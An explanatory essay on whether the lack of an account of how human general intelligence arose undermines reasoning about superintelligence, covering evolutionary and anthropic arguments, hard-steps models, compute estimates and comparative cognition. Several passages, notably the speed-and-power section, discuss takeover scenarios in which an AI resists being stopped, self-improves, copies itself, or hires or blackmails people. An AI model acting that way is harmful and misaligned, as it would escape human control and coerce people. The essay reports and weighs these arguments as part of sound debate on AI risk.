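# Can We Reason About Superintelligence Without Knowing How Human General Intelligence Arose?

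## What the objection says and who makes it

A superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Nobody has built one, but a large literature discusses what one would do. Much of it is about the danger that the machine might redesign itself, outwit anyone who tried to stop it, and end up deciding what happens to the human species. Some critics reply that nobody can know any of this, because humans are the only known case of general intelligence and nobody knows what produced it. They think this leaves claims about machines with godlike powers unconstrained.

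The objection targets an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good set out in 1964. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted by the blogger jefftk, 2026, in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), divides the current version into three claims: within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI; this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task; and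 those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams notes that each claim combines a view about direction with one about speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and still doubt the speed.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in very many domains, including new ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, illustrate it in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles under the sea. Humans can go faster and deeper in machines they designed, though evolution never selected their ancestors for either ability.

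An origin account explains which causes produced general intelligence in humans. A good one would settle, for instance, how much brain size contributed and how much language or teaching did. This is different from a theory of how intelligence works. A physiologist can explain how a heart pumps without knowing how hearts evolved. Critics do not always distinguish between the two kinds of explanation, and some of the objection's appeal comes from confusing them.

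### The premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. Humans are the only known case of general intelligence.
2. We have no agreed origin account of it.
3. Without an origin account, we cannot tell which human traits would carry over to a machine, or which would grow in it.
4. So nothing constrains claims about what a superintelligence could do.

This objection has no single source and has to be assembled from several writers, most of whom hold only part of it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, sorts about three dozen objections to AI risk into six groups but does not include this one. The nearest entries are that no obvious path leads from current AI to human-level AI, and that superintelligence is impossible. A typical part of the argument appears in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which claims that extinction by a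 rogue AI depends on dubious assumptions, including some about the long-term evolution of life and intelligence.

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, comes closest to making the full objection. He calls our ancestors' evolution "the only known case of thought starting up anywhere in the universe". The *Intelligence Primer* (2020) calls the difficulty of studying intelligence when we are the only example the n = 1 problem. Deutsch also traces mistakes about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mistakes about human origins. People generally assume that evolution favoured our ancestors for their ability to innovate. He argues that if it had, progress should have been rapid as soon as thinkers existed, but instead there were hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis. He concludes that the human brain evolved to preserve cultural knowledge. People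 who hold the usual view will expect a newly built thinking machine to start inventing at once, and Deutsch's account removes one reason to expect this.

That example shows that an origin account would be useful, but the objection holds only if we cannot reason about superintelligence without one. Deutsch himself does not believe this. He maintains that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough speed and memory, because any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. Whether or not he is right, he is proposing a substantial limit on what a superintelligence could be, and he derives it from the theory of computation rather than from how humans evolved.

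The web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes a better case for the third premise in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb that October. He observes that physicists at Los Alamos could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He compares our understanding of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century. Alchemists, he says, kept notebooks, asked good questions and were right that matter consists of tiny bits. But they were obsessed with mercury because it was the one metal that was liquid at room temperature, which turned out to matter very little. Cegłowski thinks we have similar clues about minds, such as that intelligent creatures sleep and dream, have emotions, and need long childhoods. Some of these facts may be central and others may matter little, and we do not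 yet know which.

This is a difficulty for anyone who argues from human traits to machine traits. It applies to both sides of the debate, though, and Cegłowski sometimes forgets this when he makes his own predictions about machines.

### Three conclusions and four questions

People who say that we cannot reason about superintelligence may mean that we cannot build it, predict what it could do, or judge the risk from it. Each claim needs its own argument. Deutsch has defended the first, comparing the hope of making an AGI without understanding how it works to the hope that skyscrapers will fly if we build them tall enough. But people can build things whose behaviour they cannot predict, so not knowing what a superintelligence could do does not show that it will never exist. It does not settle how great the risk is either. Someone who cannot tell what a machine would do has no grounds for calling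 it safe, and needs some further principle for deciding how to act without that knowledge.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi went from the first conclusion to the third in a short video for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Her colleague Olle Häggström (2026) transcribes the passage in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. Hattiangadi argues that nobody knows how to build machines smarter than us, so nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build them. She concludes that the prospect is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern. Häggström finds this conclusion ambiguous. It could mean that smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is very improbable, or that we should ignore the possibility however probable it is. His main complaint is that the argument is not specific to AI. By the same reasoning, there would be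 no basis for concern about any technology that does not yet exist, including the atomic bomb in August 1939, when Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about it.

That reply succeeds against the video. It is weaker against the four-step version, which relies on a problem specific to intelligence, that we have only one natural example and don't know what caused it. Szilard also had experimental evidence, since chemists in Berlin had split uranium some months before the letter. A critic can accept everything Häggström says about 1939 and still think the study of minds looks more like alchemy than nuclear physics.

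It also matters what the claim about superintelligence is. The objection could succeed on some of these questions and fail on others:

- Possibility: can any system greatly exceed humans across the board?
- Height: how far above humans could its abilities go?
- Speed: how fast could it get there?
- Power: how much control over people and events would those abilities give it?

### Possibility and height

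Cegłowski's talk, which Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending in June, attributes six premises to Bostrom: thinking minds exist; the brain is an ordinary configuration of matter, which we could in principle copy; many other kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level; computers still have plenty of room to get smaller and faster; an artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics; and whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself repeatedly. Together, these premises lead to the scenario Cegłowski mocks, in which a paper-clip factory's computer improves itself to "Godlike powers" and fills the universe with paper clips.

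He hardly disputes that superintelligence is possible. He says most people will easily accept that the brain is ordinary matter, and he offers a good analogy for minds beyond our own. Before industrialization, someone who saw a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster. Evolution had no direct path to a motorcycle; it had to produce humans first, and they built one. Deutsch is firmer about the possibility of AGI. In an earlier essay, which the Oxford Martin School carries, he wrote that AGI must be possible because of a deep property of the laws of physics, even though nobody was close to knowing how brains do what they do.

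The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) makes this objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote it on 10 September, the day after several employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. Newport answered, "We have no idea how to create such machines", and said we do not even know whether they are possible. If they are, he argued, we are many key technical innovations away, and scaling up large language models will not be nearly enough.

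Those statements are hard to reconcile. If nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, nobody knows how many innovations are missing, and the number could be small. Newport may be right that superintelligence is far off, but he would need evidence from present systems to show it, and the post offers little. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. That is a sensible rule for setting priorities, but applying it to superintelligence also requires evidence of how close we are.

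Critics have more grounds to object to claims about how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Cegłowski's talk uses the objection in its purest form here. He complains that we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, so we do not know whether it can be maximised. He suggests that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter being might sink into existential despair or spend its days in contemplation. He allows that the ceiling could be twice the human level or sixty thousand times it, and calls this an empirical question that we do not know how to answer.

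Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, applies the psychologist Joel Michell's test for whether an attribute is a true quantity. Amounts of a true quantity, such as length, add up to larger amounts, while some attributes can only be ordered. An IQ score gives a person's place relative to the average of a reference group. The scale has no zero, so 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. Brock compares it with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium, also denies that intelligence is a single dimension. The psychologist Steven Pinker has debated with Aaronson, a computer scientist, whether superintelligence is a coherent concept.

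Brock's argument counts against claims that a machine will be a thousand times smarter than a person, and against linear extrapolations from the school grades that successive models have supposedly reached. It doesn't undermine the definition of superintelligence, because saying that a system beats the best humans in nearly every domain requires only a ranking in each. Diamond scratches corundum whatever hardness numbers we assign them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made a similar argument in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, and that whatever makes them better must have evolved for other tasks, since no brain has a module for marine engineering. One can say this without a definition of intelligence or an agreed history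 of it.

### Speed and power

Cegłowski disputes the idea that a machine could improve itself quickly. He argues that intelligent creatures need long childhoods, and that the first AI would have only humans to learn from, at human pace. He could not make himself a great neurosurgeon by operating on the part of his brain that does neurosurgery, because the brain is too interconnected, and an artificial mind might be too. The successful AI of 2016 came from training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, and he saw no way to improve a trained network except by retraining it on more data. He adds that an intelligent machine may not be motivated to improve itself, citing his smartest roommate, who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft.

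MIRI answered by comparing a doctor's experience with the data available to a machine. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years has seen 100,000 visits, which is roughly what Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A program trained on one year of the service's data would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. Unlike a surgeon, software can also patch itself and restart, or copy itself. The calculation shows how much experience a machine could have, but not how much it would learn from each case. It still weakens the argument from childhood, which itself drew a conclusion about machines from human and animal development, exactly the kind of inference the objection rules out.

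Newport calls recursive self-improvement a warmed-over version of a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s, and a crutch for people who would rather not discuss technical details. The idea's age is not evidence for or against it. He is right to ask for technical details, and evidence about how AI research proceeds may or may not supply them.

The critics' best argument is about power. Bostrom explained in a 2015 radio interview that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, that the fate of gorillas therefore depends on what humans do, and that smarter machines could be just as powerful relative to us. Mike Brock replies in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) that the gorilla gives the listener only a picture of helplessness. He says the comparison leaves out which capacities would put us in the gorilla's place, and how a machine's accomplishments would turn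 into power over people who may oppose it. The argument moves from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own", so the word "smarter" covers several separate claims before extinction is mentioned. Erik Larson makes a related complaint in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), arguing that we learn less about AI from thought experiments like the paper-clip machine than about our own intuitions and fears.

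Cegłowski illustrates the same gap with animals. He argues that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and that Einstein would have had to use force, which the cat might have resisted successfully. He also cites the Australian soldiers who failed to cull emus with machine guns in the 1930s. Cegłowski doubts, too, that a lone mind can achieve much. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make a microchip.

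Some of this is easy to answer. MIRI notes that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to catch the cat. People, unlike cats, also respond to wages, arguments and blackmail. Humans once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control, so a single lost campaign against emus proves little about a long contest. The machine might also not be alone, since a server farm could run many copies that share whatever any one of them learns. These replies make it plausible that ability would bring power, but they don't establish how much power or against which defences, so Brock's request for the missing steps has not been met.

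But Brock asks for an argument, whereas the objection holds that none is available. He says outright that we can evaluate software without solving the philosophy of mind, provided the tests support the particular claim. He does not demand an account of how human general intelligence arose.

Defenders of reasoning about superintelligence usually make two replies to the objection. The first is that engineers often build things they do not understand. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, and that gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts an AI system during training, does not require its users to understand intelligence either. The second is that failing to predict a capability does not show that it will be absent.

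## What a single case of general intelligence can prove

A single example proves that a thing is possible, which is why people call such a case an existence proof. But critics are right that one example is a small sample. Someone who has seen only one member of a class cannot tell how common the class is, how much its members vary, or how hard it would be to make another.

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so matter can be generally intelligent with that little mass and power. This follows from the premise that the brain is ordinary matter, which Cegłowski thinks most people will accept. We don't need to know how human intelligence arose to reach this conclusion, because it would hold whether language, cooking or a changing climate did most to produce the human mind. Engineers can also use more matter and power than a brain does. A data centre that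 draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

The human case shows that general intelligence is possible at the human level. It does not show that anything could be much smarter than a person, or that silicon can do what neurons do. It is also weak evidence about how hard general intelligence is to produce, although many people have thought otherwise.

### Blind evolution and human engineers

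The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it, and he thought animal and human minds should give us similar confidence in AI. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, we probably can too, before long.

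Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break this argument into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

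Shulman and Bostrom regard the first step as well established and grant the fourth. The third step depends on how engineers compare with natural selection. In his slide talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and fairly easy for modern humans. Evolution tries random mutations and keeps nearby improvements, while people can plan and use theory, but people have far less time and far fewer trials. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers must come from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the argument, since sufficiently clever programmers could solve even problems that defeat blind search.

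Shulman illustrates a deeper problem with the second step by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it probably isn't absurdly hard to evolve. If it were, we would not expect to find it here. The same inference about intelligence is suspect, because intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a universe in which workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. Every civilisation there would still find an unbroken line of ancestors leading to itself, just as we do.

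### A worked example

Suppose intelligence arises either on half of all suitable planets or on one in a billion, and we initially consider the two equally likely. Suppose also that the universe contains a trillion suitable planets.

The naive calculation treats Earth as a planet picked at random and then checked for intelligence. The chance of finding intelligence is 0.5 if it is common and 0.000000001 if it is rare. The first number is 500 million times the second, so the odds move from even to 500 million to one in favour of intelligence being common, a probability of 99.9999998%.

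But nobody picked Earth in advance. The trillion planets contain about 500 billion civilisations if intelligence is common and about a thousand if it is rare. In both cases, every civilisation finds that intelligence arose on its own planet. Because that observation was certain under both hypotheses, it cannot favour either one, and the odds stay even.

The universe must be large for our existence to provide no evidence at all that intelligence is common. If Earth were the only suitable planet, there would be a one-in-a-billion chance of anybody existing under the pessimistic hypothesis, so our existence would be strong evidence that intelligence is common. With a billion suitable planets, the chance of at least one civilisation is about 63% even under that hypothesis, so our existence would raise the probability that intelligence is common only from 50% to about 61%.

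Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right. It follows from the self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in their reference class, a chosen group such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, your own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If civilisations are about the same size in both cases, this favours the hypothesis with 500 billion civilisations over the one with a thousand by a factor of 500 million, which restores the naive answer in full.

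Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show how the rules differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake in one of the rooms. Under self-sampling, heads and tails are equally likely at first. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. Under self-indication, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that your room is one of the first ten then makes heads and tails equally likely.

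Both rules have problems. The results of self-sampling depend on the reference class, and it is unclear how to choose one. Self-indication can overwhelm almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if biological evidence favoured their one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. They must also be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if they gave that idea any positive probability to begin with. Self-indication deserves suspicion because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, and it would be unwise to base a forecast about AI on it.

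How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Learning what caused human intelligence would not settle that question, though it might give us separate evidence about how hard general intelligence is to produce.

### Evidence that survives the selection effect

Even under self-sampling, some facts about Earth are still informative, because intelligent observers could have existed without them. Suppose that echolocation exists either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Finding echolocation here makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to the separate evolution of complex learning and tool use in crows and octopuses. Our existence guarantees that such abilities arose once among our own ancestors, but not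 that they arose in other lineages.

This evidence counts against the view that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to clever animals, but it doesn't cover the stages before and after. These animals share a remote ancestor that already had neurons, and getting that far may have required great luck. The last step, to human-level intelligence, could also be difficult, since no other living species has reached it. But if a dominant toolmaking species prevents others from evolving, our being alone would be only weak evidence of that difficulty.

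The timing of our appearance is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's stable lifetime of ten billion years. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to a star's lifetime. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared long ago. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and on the few that did, it would tend to take a large part of the time available. Carter concluded that the typical time is much longer and that creatures like us are therefore rare.

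He explained the delay by hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order, and that each has a small, constant chance per year once the previous one is complete. The probability that all of them are complete by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ, and the difficulty of the steps affects only the constant of proportionality. That constant cancels if we consider only planets that finish within their habitable window T, so the probability that such a planet has finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The average time left after the last step is therefore T/(n + 1).

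If Earth's window is about 5.5 billion years and 1 billion remain, n + 1 is 5.5, which suggests four or five hard steps. The estimate is loose, as the chances of having at least a billion years left make clear:

| Number of hard steps | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 37% |
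| 7 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2% |

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar calculation with 1.1 billion years remaining and found that 21% of planets with seven hard steps would have completed them as early as Earth did. So the data fit anything from one hard step to seven or more, but they are strong evidence against dozens.

The formula counts hard steps without measuring how hard they are. Hanson explains why with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take about 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, the two easiest locks still look easy, but the other three seem to take about a quarter of an hour each. A lock that would normally take a million years would look the same. Similarly, Earth could have passed only four hard steps and still be the only success among an enormous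 number of planets.

The model is more useful for estimating when the hard steps occurred. If five hard steps led to us and the last came recently, the other four should be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period probably contained at most one hard step. That is encouraging for AI, because engineers do not have to recreate earlier developments such as the cell. But the objection still holds if there was one hard step in this period, because that step could be general intelligence itself. Carter originally proposed two candidates for hard steps, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

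### Were there any hard steps?

The answer also depends on how long Earth will remain habitable, and recent estimates are longer. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, note that most earlier work gave life on land about a billion more years, while a newer model gives it 1.6 to 1.86 billion. They found that rapid seafloor weathering could shorten this, but that life on land would still likely have more than a billion years left. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used three-dimensional climate models and found that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years. With that figure, the window is 6.3 billion years, n + 1 is 3.5, and the best estimate falls from four or five hard steps to two or three.

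Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) make a more radical criticism in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, which *Science Advances* published in February 2025. They propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. People usually regard these as improbable because each seems to have happened only once.

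Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. A transition may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no trace we can recognise. Biologists long believed, for instance, that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so independently within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed. The first lineage to make a transition may also occupy the available niche and keep out later ones. Or it may destroy the conditions that made the transition possible, as photosynthesis did when it filled the air with oxygen and ended the chemistry in which life began.

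They also use oxygen to explain our late arrival. They infer from the altitude of the highest permanent settlements that people need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen. Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Carter could not think of any particular reason for evolution to have been delayed so long, but the slow build-up of oxygen is a good candidate.

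In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each transition might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he finds it hard to explain without hard steps why the gaps between the great transitions are roughly equal and about as long as the time life has left, as the formula predicts. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between their five candidates at 0.84 billion years, close to the older estimate of one billion years remaining. It is less close to 1.8 billion, although the model allows for variation of that size. The even spacing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Hanson and others had proposed it as a test for candidates.

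Hanson's stronger argument is that we see no civilisations spreading across space, so something on the way from dead matter to that stage must be extremely unlikely. It may be a series of hard steps in our past, a single stroke of luck in a planet's starting conditions, or an obstacle still ahead of us.

Mills and colleagues suggest testing their account against Carter's model by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on Earth-like planets. Such atmospheres should be common if the transitions were easy. They do not claim to have refuted Carter's model. If they are right, Earth's history no longer gives us a reason to think that intelligence is hard to evolve, but the selection effect still prevents us from concluding that it is easy. Their account would help AI forecasters in one respect, because a shortage of oxygen that delayed evolution would not delay software development.

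### Evolution's computation as an upper bound

People have also used evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to create general intelligence. If natural selection produced it by trial and error, then a computer that repeated the whole search should produce it too, and any cleverer method should take less computation. The computation in evolution's search would then be an upper bound on the amount needed.

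Shulman and Bostrom tried to calculate how much computation it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They start with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers with electric power don't need to evolve a metabolism. To estimate how many neurons the world's animals have, they begin with insects, which make up much of the animal mass on land. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at a time, and if each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, together they have 10²⁴. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about a thousand operations per second, and a highly detailed one takes billions. Fitting a billion years of this into a one-year run would require a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (The lower figure is hard to reproduce, since their least demanding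 neuron model gives 10³⁴.) A year has about 30 million seconds, so the total is between roughly 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹ operations.

The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips, would not close the gap. But they thought engineers could search far more efficiently than natural selection, which was not directed at intelligence and often acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. This might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and they saw no good way to tell. Their total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment.

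Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. Her central estimate was that nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations over evolutionary history. She treated this as one of several possible anchors for how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and as a high one.

All these totals describe a single planet's history, so they are upper bounds only if Earth was not unusually lucky. If intelligence arises on one suitable planet in a billion, someone replaying evolution should expect to need about a billion attempts, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ becomes 10⁵⁰. The selection effect could therefore undermine the bound as well as the original argument, though less so if the luck came early, in the origin of life or of complex cells, because a programmer can skip those stages.

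Actual AI development has used far less computation. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

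Cotra's 10⁴¹ is a million billion times larger than 10²⁶. Developers have obtained a wide range of useful abilities without anything like a replay of evolution, so evolution's total is a poor guide to how much computation those abilities require. Whether 10²⁶ operations are enough for general intelligence depends on whether these models count as a second case of it. The two numbers also measure different work. Evolution began with simple nervous systems and had no teacher, while Claude learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, and Kaplan's figure includes none of the computation that went into producing the people who wrote it.

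## What biology knows about how human intelligence arose

Biologists agree on an outline of how human general intelligence arose, although the objection's second premise is that we have no agreed account of it. For a long time after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, our ancestors' brains were only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) dates the tripling of brain size to the last four million years. According to *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), the brain makes up about 2% of a modern person's weight but uses about 20% of the energy. Biologists disagree about what the extra tissue enabled our ancestors to do, and why it was worth the energy for them and not for other apes.

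### Counting neurons

The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count the neurons in a brain using detergent, which breaks down the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Researchers stir the nuclei into an even suspension, count those in a small sample and multiply to estimate the total. *All brains are made of this* brings together counts made this way for 27 mammal species, 12 of them primates.

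Neuron counts show that the relation between neuron number and brain mass differs between groups of mammals. Rodents with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates the neurons stay small, so a brain with ten times as many is only about eleven times as heavy. Humans fit the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that our brain has the expected mass for its number of neurons and that our cerebral cortex has the usual share of them. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan.

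The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* places 16 billion of those in the cortex. That total came from the brains of four men, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion is far more than any other primate has.

Neuron number cannot be the whole explanation, though. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, more than a human has, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Even if only cortical neurons matter, humans may not have the most. A 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion of them, about twice as many as we have. Unless some of these counts are wrong, having many cortical neurons is not enough to produce human intelligence.

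Some experimental evidence suggests that evolution can add neurons by enlarging a brain. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, studied guppies from lines bred for large or small brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in relative brain mass, with corresponding differences in neuron number. But breeders selected those fish, whereas in the wild the benefits of a larger brain have to outweigh the energy it uses. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking let our ancestors escape the energy limit that other apes face. Archaeologists have firm evidence of regular fire use only from about 400,000 years ago, so cooking may have sustained the later brain expansion without having started it.

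### More capacity, or a special ability?

Many psychologists have looked for a single ability that made humans different, such as grammar or the ability to reason about other minds. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) call such explanations "silver bullet" theories. They think a general increase in capacity explains the facts better, and define capacity as the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time.

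Their evidence is that humans do better even on tasks that have nothing to do with language or social life. In one task, an animal has to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects to find food. Cats and raccoons were still choosing at random after 4,800 trials. The table gives some of their other figures.

| Task | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to reach 90% correct at odd-one-out | 203 at ages 3–5; 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208; monkeys 3,508 |
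| Trials to reach 90% correct at telling sequences apart | 30 | Macaques 400 |
| Cards tracked in a pair-matching game | 12 | Chimpanzees and macaques, fewer than 4 |
| Time to learn a large set of pictures | 2,500 in five hours | Baboons, 3,500–5,000 in three to five years |

Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a difference in quantity could become a difference in kind. Somebody who can hold only three items in mind will never notice the repetition in ABAB, because it appears only with the fourth. They tested this with a program that looks for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For very short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so the program could only memorise them. Once it could hold more than four or five items, it began to find rules that extended to new cases.

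One study compared a child with a young bonobo, both of whom learned from infancy to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Yet the bonobo understood word order well enough to distinguish putting water in the Coke from putting Coke in the water. It had trouble with requests that listed two items, such as to give Kelly the peas and the sweet potatoes.

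The theory has three weaknesses. First, as Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge, nobody has a direct measure of capacity that works across species, so they infer capacity from the same kinds of performance it is supposed to explain. Second, humans come to these tests with words and years of teaching, which improve memory. Third, the proposed biological cause of the increase, a denser cortex, needs revising, because Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that humans have more cortex at an ordinary primate density.

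### What children learn from others

The best-known case for a special ability comes from a study by Esther Herrmann and her colleagues, published in *Science* in 2007. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On tasks about learning from others, communicating and reading intentions, the children got 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. The researchers concluded that young children have better social skills than apes but are not generally cleverer, and that these skills make them cleverer later by letting them acquire the knowledge of their group.

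Critics point out that all the experimenters were human, which may have helped the children most in the social tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest instead that social learning may need more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with the demonstrator. They cite an experiment with a three-stage puzzle box, in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only children of three and four reached the third. That result would be expected whether humans have special social skills or more general capacity.

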